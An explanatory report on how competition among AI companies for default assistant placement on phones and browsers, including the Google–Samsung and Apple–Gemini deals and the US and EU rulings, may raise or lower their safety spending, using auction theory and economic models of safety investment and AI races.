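# How competition for default assistant placement shapes AI safety investment

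## Default placement, the companies that compete for it and the kinds of safety spending

A default assistant is the artificial intelligence (AI) assistant that a phone, computer or browser uses unless the user changes it. AI assistants, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Apple's Siri, answer questions and carry out tasks in response to typed or spoken requests. Phone makers, browser makers, wireless carriers and operating system owners decide which assistant a user sees first. AI companies compete for that position and sometimes pay for it, just as Google has paid for default placement of its search engine for more than a decade.

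Competition for default placement could either raise or lower what AI companies spend on the safety of their products. Almost no research measures the effect directly. Most of the relevant evidence is about search engines, so applying it to assistants takes some inference.

### What a default is and who assigns it

In the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta's *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) defined a default search engine as one that a browser developer sets to answer queries "if a user takes no action to select a particular search engine". The same definition works for assistants. A default placement is the position held by a search engine or assistant that is set to answer a user's queries unless the user selects another.

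The distributor is the firm that assigns the default. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the opinion that preceded the judgment, lists browser developers, device manufacturers and wireless carriers as the kinds of firm with which Google had made its search deals. Owners of operating systems should also count as distributors, because they decide which buttons and data an assistant can use on phones that other firms build.

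A single phone has several access points to assign, which are places where a user can start a search or call an assistant. Samsung's Galaxy S26, shown in February 2026, illustrates the main types. Samsung's phones have a search bar on the home screen and a dock at the bottom of the screen. A 2025 agreement between Google and Samsung counted the search bar as one access point and the Chrome browser's place in the dock as another, and Google paid for each separately, device by device, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. A long press on the side button calls an assistant. On the previous model, the Galaxy S25, the press opened Gemini by default, according to Notebookcheck. S26 owners can pick a preferred assistant in the settings and change what the button opens, according to Android Authority's *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has* (2026).

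The phone also responds to wake words, spoken phrases that start an assistant. "Hey Google" starts Google's assistant. Samsung first announced "Hey Plex" for the assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, then changed it to "Hey Perplexity", according to 9to5Google's *Galaxy S26 switching to ‘Hey Perplexity’ wake word*. Both assistants come installed on the phone, along with Samsung's Bixby.

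Installation alone gives an assistant a weak position. Mehta found that Motorola agreed to put Perplexity's app on its new phones, but without a place on the home screen or a wake word. Having three assistants on one phone may also weaken the default one. Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) cites internal research in which nearly eight in ten users relied on more than two types of AI agent. However, that figure comes from a press release promoting a third assistant, and people who use several assistants may still send most requests to the one the phone's button opens.

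The default also governs what an assistant can do after the user has called it. On phones that run Google's Android, Gemini has almost exclusive use of voice activation, information about what the user is doing, and control over other apps, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Assistants that users install themselves lack these powers. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) traced one such gap to a design decision by Google. Only the default assistant can use AppSearch, Android's central channel to the data that apps store on the phone, and only one assistant can be the default at a time.

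A phone maker can also give an assistant access to its own apps. Samsung, for example, lets Perplexity read from and write to its Notes, Calendar, Gallery, Clock and Reminder apps. A default assistant may read the user's mail and send replies, so a failure can do more harm than one by a default search engine, which returns a page of results.

### Owning the device, paying for a position and supplying the model

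Google has reached the default position in three different ways, and the money moves differently in each.

Google is both the AI company and the distributor on its own Pixel phones, so it assigns the power button to Gemini without letting rivals bid. On Samsung's phones, it pays to have Gemini installed. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in court in 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January of that year. Samsung received a fixed monthly amount for each device with Gemini installed, plus a percentage of the app's subscription and advertising revenue (Nylen, *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*).

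A placement payment is money that an AI or search company pays a distributor for a position. It can include a fixed amount and a percentage of revenue, called a revenue share. Samsung collects the fixed amount whatever users do with Gemini. It earns more from the revenue share when users subscribe or see more advertisements (Gemini had none at the time of the testimony), so the share gives Samsung a stake in how much money the assistant makes from each user.

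An AI company's bid for default placement can include more than cash. Mehta's judgment restricts what Google may offer as "consideration", which he defined as anything of value, including preferential licences, marketing and technical support, and certification of hardware. The definition does not exclude safety work, such as extra testing on a phone maker's devices, which an AI company could offer as part of a bid.

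A supply payment goes the other way, from the distributor to an AI company that provides the model behind the distributor's own assistant. Apple reportedly pays Google for the Gemini technology in Siri, for example. The user sees only the distributor's brand. Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argued in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that such a supplier has something close to a default position, perhaps a firmer one than a search engine has, because users can switch search engines but may be unable to switch the model inside an assistant. She also gave the opposing view, that a model is a component like a camera lens, which phone makers choose without consulting their customers.

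An observer who sees only one of two contracts between the same companies also cannot tell which company is really the buyer. Google pays Apple far more for search than Apple pays Google for AI, and Scott Morton pointed out that Google could easily increase the search payment by more than the whole AI payment. Google would then in effect be paying Apple to use Gemini.

### Safety investment, by who bears the harm

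Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to reducing harm from its AI, plus any release delay it accepts for that purpose. Delay counts because a company that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up two months of revenue from it and gives rivals time to catch up. Spending that only makes an assistant faster or more pleasant to use does not count. Spending on accuracy is a borderline case, since a correct answer about a drug dose both improves the service and reduces the risk of harm.

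Companies have different reasons to prevent different harms, depending on who feels the failure.

User-visible safety is protection against failures that users can notice, such as dangerous advice or a leak of private data. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, recalled a mild example from Google's early AI products, which recommended glue as a pizza topping. A user can see that mistake and try another assistant. But some dangerous advice falls outside this category, because someone who follows plausible but wrong medical advice may never connect the result with the assistant, in which case the company doesn't lose a customer.

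Distributor-borne harm is the reputational damage or legal liability a distributor faces when an assistant on its devices fails. Suppose the owner of a Galaxy phone asks the assistant opened by the side button to reply to a landlord, and it sends the reply, including bank details, to the wrong contact. The owner may well blame Samsung, whose name is on the phone, even if another company built the model. A footnote to Samsung's Perplexity announcement disclaims any guarantee of the accuracy or reliability of AI output. This may help Samsung in court, but it does little to protect the phone's reputation.

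Third-party harm, which includes misuse and large-scale accidents, falls on people who are neither users nor parties to the deal. For example, a criminal might use a phone's assistant to look for flaws in a hospital's software. The assistant does what its user wants, the patients have no contract with anyone involved, and nobody may ever learn which assistant the attacker used. Preventing such misuse means refusing some legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones, which can make the product seem worse to its users.

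A single failure can cause more than one kind of harm. A leaked inbox harms its owner, exposes everyone who wrote to that owner, and may drive a customer away from the phone maker. But a company with a reason to prevent one kind of harm may not have a reason to prevent the others, so the incentive for each kind is examined separately below.

### Two hypotheses about the effect of competition

On one view, distributors push AI companies towards safety. A phone maker wants its customers to buy their next phone from it too, and an assistant that misbehaves makes the phone look bad. The phone maker can also judge assistants better than an ordinary user can, because it can test several before it signs a contract. It can write conditions into that contract and change partners when it ends. An AI company that wants its assistant to be the default would then have to invest in whatever the distributor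 checks.

Apple's conduct gives this view some support. Kahn and Nolan reported that Apple does not allow partners to train their models on its users' data, so an AI company must accept that privacy condition to get Apple's business. Apple also argues that opening its system to outside firms would harm privacy and security, which it treats as part of its brand. Scott Morton rejected this as a reason for keeping rivals out, partly because Apple could set standards for the firms it admits. Her objection is about excluding rivals, but a distributor could also use such standards to raise safety.

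The other view is that the default position goes to the company with the newest features, the earliest release and the most revenue per user. Buyers in a shop can see a product's features but not its safety tests. Apple said it chose Gemini because it offered "the most capable foundation". The reputational damage to Apple that Kahn and Nolan described came from being late. Customers brought a class action after the company advertised AI features that were not yet on the phone. A distributor with that experience has reason to fear delays, including the release delays that are one form of safety investment.

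Paying for default placement adds to the pressure. If a protective filter costs an AI company $1 per user each year, the company can afford to pay a distributor $1 less per user, and a rival without the filter can outbid it. Samsung had competing offers from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI when it agreed to install Gemini, and Fitzgerald testified that Google considered rivals' offers when making its own. Payments to distributors also leave a company with less money for safety staff or computing power.

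Placement payments need not reduce safety spending. Mehta found in 2025 that companies in generative AI, the technology behind these assistants, "have access to a lot of capital". A company that can raise more money can pay for placement without cutting its safety budget, and a company that wins the position gains revenue that could fund more safety work. The argument about features and speed does not depend on capital being scarce. Mehta also found "constant jockeying for a lead in quality" among AI products, but whether companies compete on safety depends on whether users and distributors count it as part of quality.

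The two views can both be right, each about a different harm. Phone makers might insist on assistants that never embarrass them but not care whether people misuse those assistants to harm strangers. AI companies might then move staff from preventing misuse to preventing embarrassment, without changing their total safety spending. Or placement might have little effect either way, if law, public pressure and the convictions of a company's leaders matter more.

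### The market in late 2026

Apple and Google control the operating systems of roughly 5 billion active phones, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Gemini has the strongest position on both systems. It is Google's own assistant on Android, Samsung now favours it over Bixby, and its models run the new Siri in Apple's iOS 27 (Adorno, 2026, *What Is The Samsung Equivalent To Siri?*). Most of the new Siri's features are unavailable in the European Union and China (Farooqui, 2026, *Apple's Siri AI troubles prove Samsung's messy multi-AI strategy was right*). Google's competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, and at the start of the year most people still reached AI tools through separate apps or a browser. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival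 assistants, most of them by August 2027, but phone makers there may still choose the default assistant and sell that placement. In the United States, Google may keep paying for placement under agreements of at most one year. Both sides in the US case have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The states in the case want the appeals court to ban all payments for the search default, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

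### Kinds of evidence

Auction theory and economic models of competition show what a profit-seeking company would do under stated assumptions, which may not fit Samsung or OpenAI. Field experiments measure how strongly defaults hold users, and so how much the position is worth. Court findings reveal private contracts and internal documents, but mainly about search. In Europe, Google auctioned places on the screen where Android users must choose a search engine, and the results show which companies win when places go to the highest bidders. The deals struck since 2024 concern assistants themselves, but the parties keep most of the terms secret. American and European rules determine what distributors may sell and which conditions they may impose. The outcome to be explained, AI companies' safety conduct, has many causes besides placement. Nobody appears to have measured how a company's safety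 spending changed after it gained or lost a default, so any answer has to combine these partial records.

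## Auction theory: what a bidder pays for a default position

A company should pay no more for a default position than the difference between its profit with the default and its profit if a rival had it. Some users would switch to the company even if it lost, so it has no reason to pay for them. The economists Yongmin Chen and Marius Schwartz worked out the consequences of this rule in *Assigning Default Position for Digital Goods* (2023) and gave a plainer account in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* (2025). They had search engines in mind, and applying their results to the safety of assistants is an inference.

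### Two firms and a charge

In the model, firms A and B offer products that do the same job, and A's is better. Each firm chooses a "charge", anything that harms the user and earns the firm revenue, such as a price, intrusive advertising or the sale of personal data. A charge of *x* harms the user by *x* and earns the firm *a* times *x*. The value of *a* is 1 for a price, above 1 for mildly annoying advertising, because the firm gains more than the user loses, and below 1 for what Chen and Schwartz call "creepy" advertising.

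The distributor gives the default to the higher bidder. The two firms then set their charges at the same time, and users decide whether to stay or switch. Users know the quality and charge of both products. Each user also has a switching cost, in effort or money, which varies from user to user. Users switch if the other product's advantage in quality, after accounting for the difference in charges, is greater than their switching cost.

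Suppose, as an invented example, that A's product is worth $3 a year more to every user than B's, switching costs are spread evenly from $0 to $30, and a equals 1. The table gives each firm's profit-maximising charge under four ways of assigning the default, assuming that everyone values the product enough to keep using it.

| Who holds the default | A's charge | B's charge | A's share of users | Combined revenue per user |
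|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for everyone | $21 | $9 | 70% | $17.40 |
| B, for everyone | $11 | $19 | 37% | $16.07 |
| Each firm, for half the users | $31 | $29 | 52% | $30.03 |
| Nobody: users choose | $3 | $0 | 100% | $3.00 |

### Which firm wins

With the default, A earns $14.70 for each user in the market (70% of them pay $21). Without it, A earns $4.03, so it will bid up to $10.67 per user. B earns $12.03 with the default and $2.70 without it, so it will bid up to $9.33, and A wins.

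Let A₁ and A₀ be A's profit with and without the default, and let B₁ and B₀ be B's. In general, A outbids B when A₁ − A₀ > B₁ − B₀, or equivalently when A₁ + B₀ > B₁ + A₀. In the second inequality, the left side is the two firms' combined profit when A holds the default, and the right side is their combined profit when B does. The default therefore goes to the firm that makes combined profit higher by holding it. In the example, the combined profits are $17.40 and $16.07, and the $1.33 difference equals the difference between the two bids.

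Chen and Schwartz point out that this rule may not hold with three or more bidders, because a bidder ignores how its win affects firms that would have lost anyway. This matters for assistants because Samsung had offers from four companies.

The better product wins the default position whenever switching costs are evenly spread or most users have high ones. The weaker product may win if most users have low switching costs. Fewer people switch when the better product is the default, so the user who is undecided about switching has a fairly low switching cost. If many users have costs near that level, a small rise in the charge drives many of them away, so both firms have to keep their charges down. Their combined profit can then be higher with the weaker product as the default.

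### Why the winner offers users less

Whichever firm wins the default tends to give users a worse deal than the loser does. When A holds the default in the example, it charges $12 more than B for a product worth only $3 more, so users are $9 worse off with A. The 30% of users whose switching costs are below $9 leave. A could keep everyone by cutting its charge to $12, but it would then earn $12 per user in the market instead of the $14.70 it earns by charging the remaining users more.

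The same thing happens if B wins. A default search engine can therefore have the better technology and still give users a worse experience, including the advertising, as some critics say of Google. Chen and Schwartz also find that when most users have high switching costs, users can be worse off with the better product as the default than with the weaker one.

The paper lists three features of real markets that could bring the auction's result closer to what users want. The leading firm may earn more than its rivals from each dollar of harm to users, for instance by targeting its advertisements better. People may use a better product more. And the distributor may consider its customers' interests as well as the bids, as Apple says it does when choosing a search engine for the iPhone.

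### Splitting the default, or letting users choose

In this model, if a regulator tries to help the weaker firm, B, by giving it the default for half of all users, users end up worse off, at least in the short run. When A holds every default, B has no captive users and must keep its charge low to attract anyone. Once B has captive users, it can charge them more, and A can then raise its charge too. In the example, both charges rise to around $30.

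The case for splitting depends on search engines improving as more people use them. If that improvement slows as an engine grows, moving users from the leader to the challenger raises the challenger's quality more than it lowers the leader's. Users might eventually gain from having two strong competitors.

A choice screen, which makes users pick a provider instead of being given one, removes the switching cost. The firms then have to compete for every user. B cuts its charge to zero, A charges only the $3 that its extra quality is worth, and everybody chooses A. Users do best with a choice screen in the short run, but B gets no users to learn from. Chen and Schwartz don't expect such an extreme result in practice, because real users have different tastes and know less about the products than users in the model do.

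### The same switching cost for everyone

*The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) assumes that all users have the same switching cost but differ in taste, with some leaning towards the dominant search engine and others towards a smaller rival. It also assumes that both engines improve with use. In this model, a default has the same effect as lowering the rival's quality by the amount of the switching cost.

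Learning magnifies that effect, so even a small switching cost can make a default valuable. Before the firms adjust their advertising, a default moves a share of users equal to σ/[2(t − η)], where σ is the switching cost, t the strength of users' tastes and η the strength of learning. If t is 1 and σ is 0.1, the default moves 5% of users when there is no learning and 25% when η is 0.8.

In Hovenkamp's model the dominant firm always outbids the smaller one, but in Chen and Schwartz's the weaker firm sometimes wins. Hovenkamp's result depends on a technical assumption about advertisers' demand. He defends that assumption partly by observing that Google does outbid its smaller rivals in practice, so Google's record isn't independent evidence for his model's prediction.

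In both models, a dominant firm shows users more unwanted advertising once it has the default. Their results differ when a smaller firm wins part of the market. Hovenkamp finds that a smaller firm's default on a single browser forces the dominant firm to cut back its advertising on all browsers, so users as a whole can gain if the deal covers few enough of them. He therefore doubts that banning default deals, or requiring a choice screen on every device, is the best policy.

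Which model fits assistants better depends partly on how much switching costs matter and how widely they vary. Switching costs may matter little for search. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) found in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* that making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. People may instead stay with a default out of habit, in which case Chen and Schwartz say much of their analysis would still apply.

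### Skimping on safety as a charge

An AI company that skips tests or runs a cheaper filter saves money and exposes people to more harm. If users can see the harm, this works like a charge in Chen and Schwartz's model, because the company gains, users lose, and some of them leave. Users with high switching costs put up with more before leaving, so the company that holds the default can skimp more than its rival.

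The risk of losing users still limits what A charges. In the example, raising the price by a dollar from $21 would bring in another 70 cents per user in the market, because 70% of users would pay it. It would also drive away one in thirty of the market's users, each of whom had been paying $21, and so lose the same 70 cents per user. A therefore stops at $21.

If users can't see the harm, none of them leave, and the company keeps all the money it saves on safety. A company that cared only about profit would then cut its safety work until something other than demand stopped it, such as the law or the distributor. Harms that users can't see include harm to third parties and bad medical advice that nobody traces to the assistant.

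The model may overstate how much a company would skimp on preventing harm that users notice. A company has several ways to make money from its users, and will prefer those that bring in the most revenue for each dollar of harm that users notice. Advertising may earn a lot and annoy users only slightly, whereas skimping on testing may save only a few cents and lead to a leak of bank details that infuriates them. A default holder that exploits its position might therefore show more advertisements but still protect its users' bank details.

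The main version of Chen and Schwartz's model also fixes each product's quality in advance, so it can't show whether winning the default would lead a company to improve its product. Bhargava, Kraemer and Wipusanawan (2024), in *Competition and Innovation by Search Engines in the Presence of Preset Defaults*, let firms invest in quality and found that a default can reduce a dominant holder's efforts to innovate and increase a challenger's. In a 2025 working paper, they named chatbots as the next market for such deals. They found that a default can encourage its holder to invest more when the product has strong network effects (it becomes more valuable as more people use it), because the holder is then more confident that the investment will tip the market in its favour. However, this would give a company a reason to invest only in the kinds of safety that attract users.

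### A worked example with two AI companies

Suppose two AI labs bid for a phone maker's default slot, which reaches 100 million users. The winning lab gets 70% of those users and the other gets 30%. Lab A earns $11.50 per user over the life of the contract, and lab B earns $10.

Suppose two labs, A and B, are bidding to be a phone's default assistant, and winning would bring either one 40 million more users than losing. A earns $11.50 per user and B earns $10, so the slot is worth $460 million to A and $400 million to B. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so A pays $400 million and gains $60 million. A wins because it earns more per user, and its assistant need not be better or safer than B's. The economist Michael Ostrovsky found that auctions in which search engines pay for each installation also tend to favor those that earn more per user.

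Suppose A considers spending $50 million on extra safety testing, which would make its assistant reliable enough to keep one more percentage point of users, or 1 million people. Keeping them would be worth $11.5 million to A. The same testing would bring B $10 million, so either lab would lose about $40 million on it. To break even, A would have to keep more than four extra percentage points of users, and B five.

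The extra users a lab gains from testing may not raise its bid for the default slot. If testing wins lab A one more percentage point of users whether or not it holds the slot, A gets 71% of users with the slot and 31% without it. The difference is still 40 points, so the slot is worth the same to A as before.

Running costs affect the bidding differently. If A alone adds a protective filter that costs $1 per user, the slot's value to A falls to $420 million, and A still wins. A would lose the slot to B if the filter cost more than $1.50 per user. If both labs have to run the $1 filter, the slot is worth $420 million to A and $360 million to B. A then wins, pays $360 million and has the same $60 million surplus as it had without the filter. The phone maker receives $40 million less, so it bears much of the cost. A lab that fears losing the slot might therefore accept a safety rule that also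 binds its rival, even if it would not add the filter alone.

### Adding an eligibility standard

The phone maker could also set an eligibility standard, a minimum safety requirement that a lab must meet for its bid to be considered. Suppose meeting the standard costs each lab $50 million, which it must spend before the auction and can't recover.

If both labs qualify, A wins, pays $400 million, and is $10 million ahead after its safety spending. B loses the $50 million it spent. If B can foresee this, it will stay out. A is then the only bidder and gets the slot for almost nothing, and the phone maker loses the $400 million that competition would have brought it.

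*Second Price Auctions with Private Entry Costs* analyses auctions in which every bidder pays an entry cost, win or lose, and the seller receives none of it. Bidding for a default position would fit this pattern if the safety work were useful only for meeting the phone maker's standard.

The phone maker could protect itself by setting a minimum price. Lab A would still qualify at any minimum up to $410 million. But the phone maker would need a good estimate of what the slot is worth to A, and would have to commit to the price before A did the safety work. Otherwise, once A had spent its $50 million on that work, the phone maker could demand almost $460 million and A would still accept. A lab that expected this would not qualify.

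Closer competition makes the problem worse. Suppose A earns only $10.50 per user, so the slot is worth $420 million to it. If both labs qualify, A outbids B by $20 million but has a net loss of $30 million after paying for its safety work. Neither lab would then want to qualify unless it expected the other to stay out. The winner keeps only the difference between the two bids, so closer bids give more of the slot's value to the phone maker and leave less to reward a lab for meeting the standard.

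Over many auctions, the distributor would bear part of the cost of a standard. McAfee and McMillan note in *Auctions with entry* that when companies keep joining an auction until entry is no longer profitable, the winner's expected profit equals the sum of all the bidders' entry costs. If three labs each spend $50 million to qualify, the winner must expect to make $150 million before its own entry cost, and the distributor has to accept a lower price to allow that profit. Levin and Smith (1994) found in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry* that sellers and society can both gain from limiting the number of potential bidders. A phone maker with a demanding standard might therefore do better to invite two or three labs than to open the auction to everyone.

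A minimum standard also gives companies no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) analyses a regulator that approves any AI model above a safety threshold. It proves that companies would do just enough to pass, or stay out if passing would cost them more than approval is worth. The paper proposes that the regulator compare approved models in random pairs and reward the safer of each pair. In simulations, this raised safety levels by about 20% and participation by up to 15%. Every company that passes under this scheme can sell its product, whereas a company bidding for a single default can pass and still lose the auction, so it has less reason to meet the standard.

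The example assumes that each lab knows exactly what the slot is worth to the other, that their shares of users stay at 70% and 30% whatever the phone maker requires, and, most importantly, that the safety work has no value outside the contract. A real AI company could use the same work in its own app, in its products for businesses and in its bids to other phone makers. If B could recover $45 million of its $50 million that way, it would risk only $5 million by qualifying, and might well enter in case A's bid turned out to be low. Standards that several distributors share would therefore discourage fewer bidders than a separate standard for each phone.

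### Scoring auctions

A distributor could instead score bids on safety as well as money. In a scoring auction, the buyer announces in advance how it will weigh price against quality, and the bidder with the highest score wins. US highway authorities use such auctions for urgent projects, weighing cost against the number of days the work will take. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) proves that a buyer who scores bids according to its true preferences always does better than one who sets minimum standards and then chooses on price alone. Every supplier delivers exactly the minimum when the buyer sets minimum standards, but under scoring each improves quality as long as the improvement adds more to its score than it costs.

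Asker and Cantillon studied buyers, but their reasoning should also apply to a seller, such as a phone maker auctioning a default. Suppose the phone maker in the example adds $60 million to the score of any bid that includes the $50 million safety package, and the winner does the safety work after the auction. Lab A can offer the package and up to $410 million in cash, for a score of $470 million. Lab B can offer the package and up to $350 million, for a score of $410 million. A wins and has to match B's score, so it provides the package and pays $350 million. It ends up $60 million ahead, as it did with no safety requirement, and B has spent nothing. The phone maker gets $50 million less in cash, but also gets safety work that it values at $60 million.

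A higher credit for safety could also change the winner. If B could spend the same $50 million on a package that the phone maker valued at $150 million, its top score would be 500, and it would beat A despite earning less per user.

The method works only if the parties can write the safety work into a contract and check it. Asker and Cantillon warn that when a contract covers only some aspects of quality, suppliers may neglect the rest. A phone maker can test how often an assistant sends a message to the wrong contact, but it would find it much harder to measure how well the assistant resists attacks nobody has seen yet. A lab that wanted a high score would therefore put its effort into reducing messaging errors. If the phone maker required labs to finish the safety work before it scored the bids, the losing labs would again have spent money for nothing.

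The distributor must also commit to its scoring rule, and it may gain by choosing one that undervalues safety. Asker and Cantillon cite earlier research showing that, under some conditions, a buyer's best rule gives quality less weight than the buyer actually places on it, because a lower weight reduces the profit of suppliers that can provide quality cheaply. If buyers keep their weights secret, bidders have to guess them. For example, other AI companies couldn't tell from Apple's public reason for choosing Gemini how many dollars a safety improvement would have been worth.

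Any credit for safety also depends on what the distributor cares about. If the phone maker valued the package at only $40 million, neither lab would offer it, because the work costs $50 million. A phone maker is more likely to put a high enough value on preventing leaks than on protecting strangers from misuse.

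## Economic models of competition and safety investment

A phone maker will reward safety work in a bid only if it gains something from a safer assistant. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses what companies gain from safety when they build products on another company's AI model and bear the cost of its accidents. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Other economists treat AI development as a race, and in most of their models competition leads AI companies to neglect safety or move too fast. None of these models includes default placement, so applying them to assistants is again an inference.

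### One provider and several buyers

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots run on one company's language model. Each chatbot lowers its agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. These accidents damage the agency's reputation or bring a fine. Both the agency and the model's provider can make accidents rarer by collecting more safety data and training the model on it.

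The companies act in four stages, each maximising its own profit:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect.
2. Each buyer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each buyer chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The buyers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It has a reason to prevent them only because buyers will pay more for a safer model.

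Before fees, each unit that a buyer sells costs it a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the part that more safety data can't reduce and k is the amount of data the buyer adds. Each data point costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The buyer stops when the next point would cost more than it saves, which gives Tsoy's investment rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

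- k* is the number of data points the buyer collects.
- k_m is the total the buyer wants, including the provider's contribution.
- n is the number of data points the provider collects, plus one for the model's original level of safety.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data suit the buyer's product.
- b is the accident cost per unit that safety data can reduce.
- β measures how quickly that cost falls as data accumulate. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost.
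- A is the buyer's sensitivity to cost, meaning the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by $1.
- λ is what the buyer pays for each data point.

As an invented example, suppose A is 1 million, b is 4 cents, λ is $1 and β is 1. The buyer then wants 200 data points in total. If n is 10,000 and ρ is 0.5, the provider's data are worth 100 points to the buyer, which collects the other 100 itself. If the provider raises n to 22,500, its data are worth 150 points, and the buyer collects only 50, so the total stays at 200. The provider's extra work saves buyers money but prevents no accidents until its contribution exceeds the total they want.

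### Why competing buyers spend more

A buyer that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The buyer gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because they only move from one firm to another.

With two buyers, the share of the gain that comes from the rival's profit is γ/2, where γ measures how similar the two products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A competing buyer's sensitivity is therefore 2/(2 − γ) times the level that would maximise industry profit. This multiple is 1.33 when γ is 0.5 and 1.82 when γ is 0.9. If β is 1, investment rises with the square root of sensitivity, so competing buyers want 15% more safety data than would maximise industry profit when γ is 0.5, and 35% more when γ is 0.9. In the example above, each buyer wants 200 data points, but industry profit would be highest at 173.

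Investment can be higher than the level that maximises the industry's profit and still be too low for its customers. Tsoy also calculated the investment that would maximise the combined benefit to companies and consumers, leaving out any direct harm from accidents, and found that two buyers always invest less than that.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to different numbers of buyers, assuming γ = 0.5, β = 1 and a provider that contributes less than buyers want. The figures are safety data per buyer, scaled so that each of two competing buyers chooses 100.

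| Number of buyers | What each buyer chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for companies and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 4 | 87 | 62 | 93 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 | 71 |

With more competitors, the gap widens between each company's safety spending and the level that would suit the industry. But each company also spends less, because a one-cent cut in accident costs per unit is worth less to a company that has a smaller market share and sells fewer units. More competition can therefore leave each company spending less on safety than before, but still more than would suit the industry.

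### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider recovers the cost of its safety work through fees, but bargaining gives it only part of the work's value to buyers. If each buyer pays a flat subscription, the provider gets half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5, then the provider's n will be only a quarter of the level that would maximise industry profit, as long as buyers are still adding data of their own.

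The buyers would gain together by paying for more data, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has collected its data. A lab has the same problem if it meets a phone maker's safety requirements before they agree on a price. Per-use fees for the model further weaken the provider's incentive to collect data, because they raise the buyers' cost per sale.

The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of buyers, because they can all use the same safety data. With enough buyers, the provider does all the safety work. Total safety per product therefore tends to fall as the first few buyers join the market and to rise once there are many.

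Moving liability from the buyers to the provider changes only the fees in this model, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability gives companies more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also reduces what they earn from each sale, which gives them less reason to invest. Spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, and may fall otherwise.

In the economic model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider's AI model or the buyers' finished products never lowers total safety as long as everyone stays in the market. But a very strict standard could make the provider leave or buyers stop using AI.

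### Phone makers as buyers

Apple's supply payments to Google resemble the fees in Tsoy's model, and Apple suffers when Siri fails. It also competes with other phone makers, so it might gain customers by making Siri more reliable than their assistants. By Tsoy's reasoning, Apple would do some safety work of its own and pay Google somewhat more for a safer model.

Samsung's deal for Gemini is a weaker match because Google pays Samsung. The bargaining could still be similar, with Samsung accepting a smaller payment for an assistant that causes it less trouble. But a phone maker that installs another company's branded assistant probably can't retrain it, though it can limit which apps the assistant controls. Most of the safety work would then depend on the AI company, whose incentive to invest in safety Tsoy found too weak.

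People also choose phones for their cameras, batteries and prices, so a phone maker may lose few sales over an assistant's mistakes. In that case, b is small and so is the resulting investment.

The model's single provider is a more serious limitation. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and concludes that their number would change only the fees, not the safety investment. But that version matches providers with buyers, for instance at random, before anyone has invested in safety. It therefore leaves out competition for placement, in which an AI company might invest in safety to win the contract. The model can suggest how much an AI company would spend on safety only once it has a phone maker as a customer.

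The same appendix considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If buyers can use one as good as the provider's, total safety investment is generally lower, because no provider does work that benefits all buyers.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk. The accident formula describes frequent, fairly small failures that companies can count and reduce with more data. Harm to third parties matters in the model only if a buyer is fined or gets bad publicity for it. The model therefore supports the claim that competition between phone makers raises spending to prevent harm that distributors bear, but it gives no reason to expect more spending to prevent misuse that nobody traces to the phone.

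### Races for a prize

Models of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that each developer in this model chooses only once, so it can't watch its rivals and respond. Other work since 2016 has studied what makes such races riskier. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists three factors: what developers know about capabilities, how large the leader's advantage is, and how safety work affects speed.

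Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, extend this approach to study how the number of competitors affects risk. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

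Once there are more than a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing to build AGI, even though each expects to lose more from it than it gains. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

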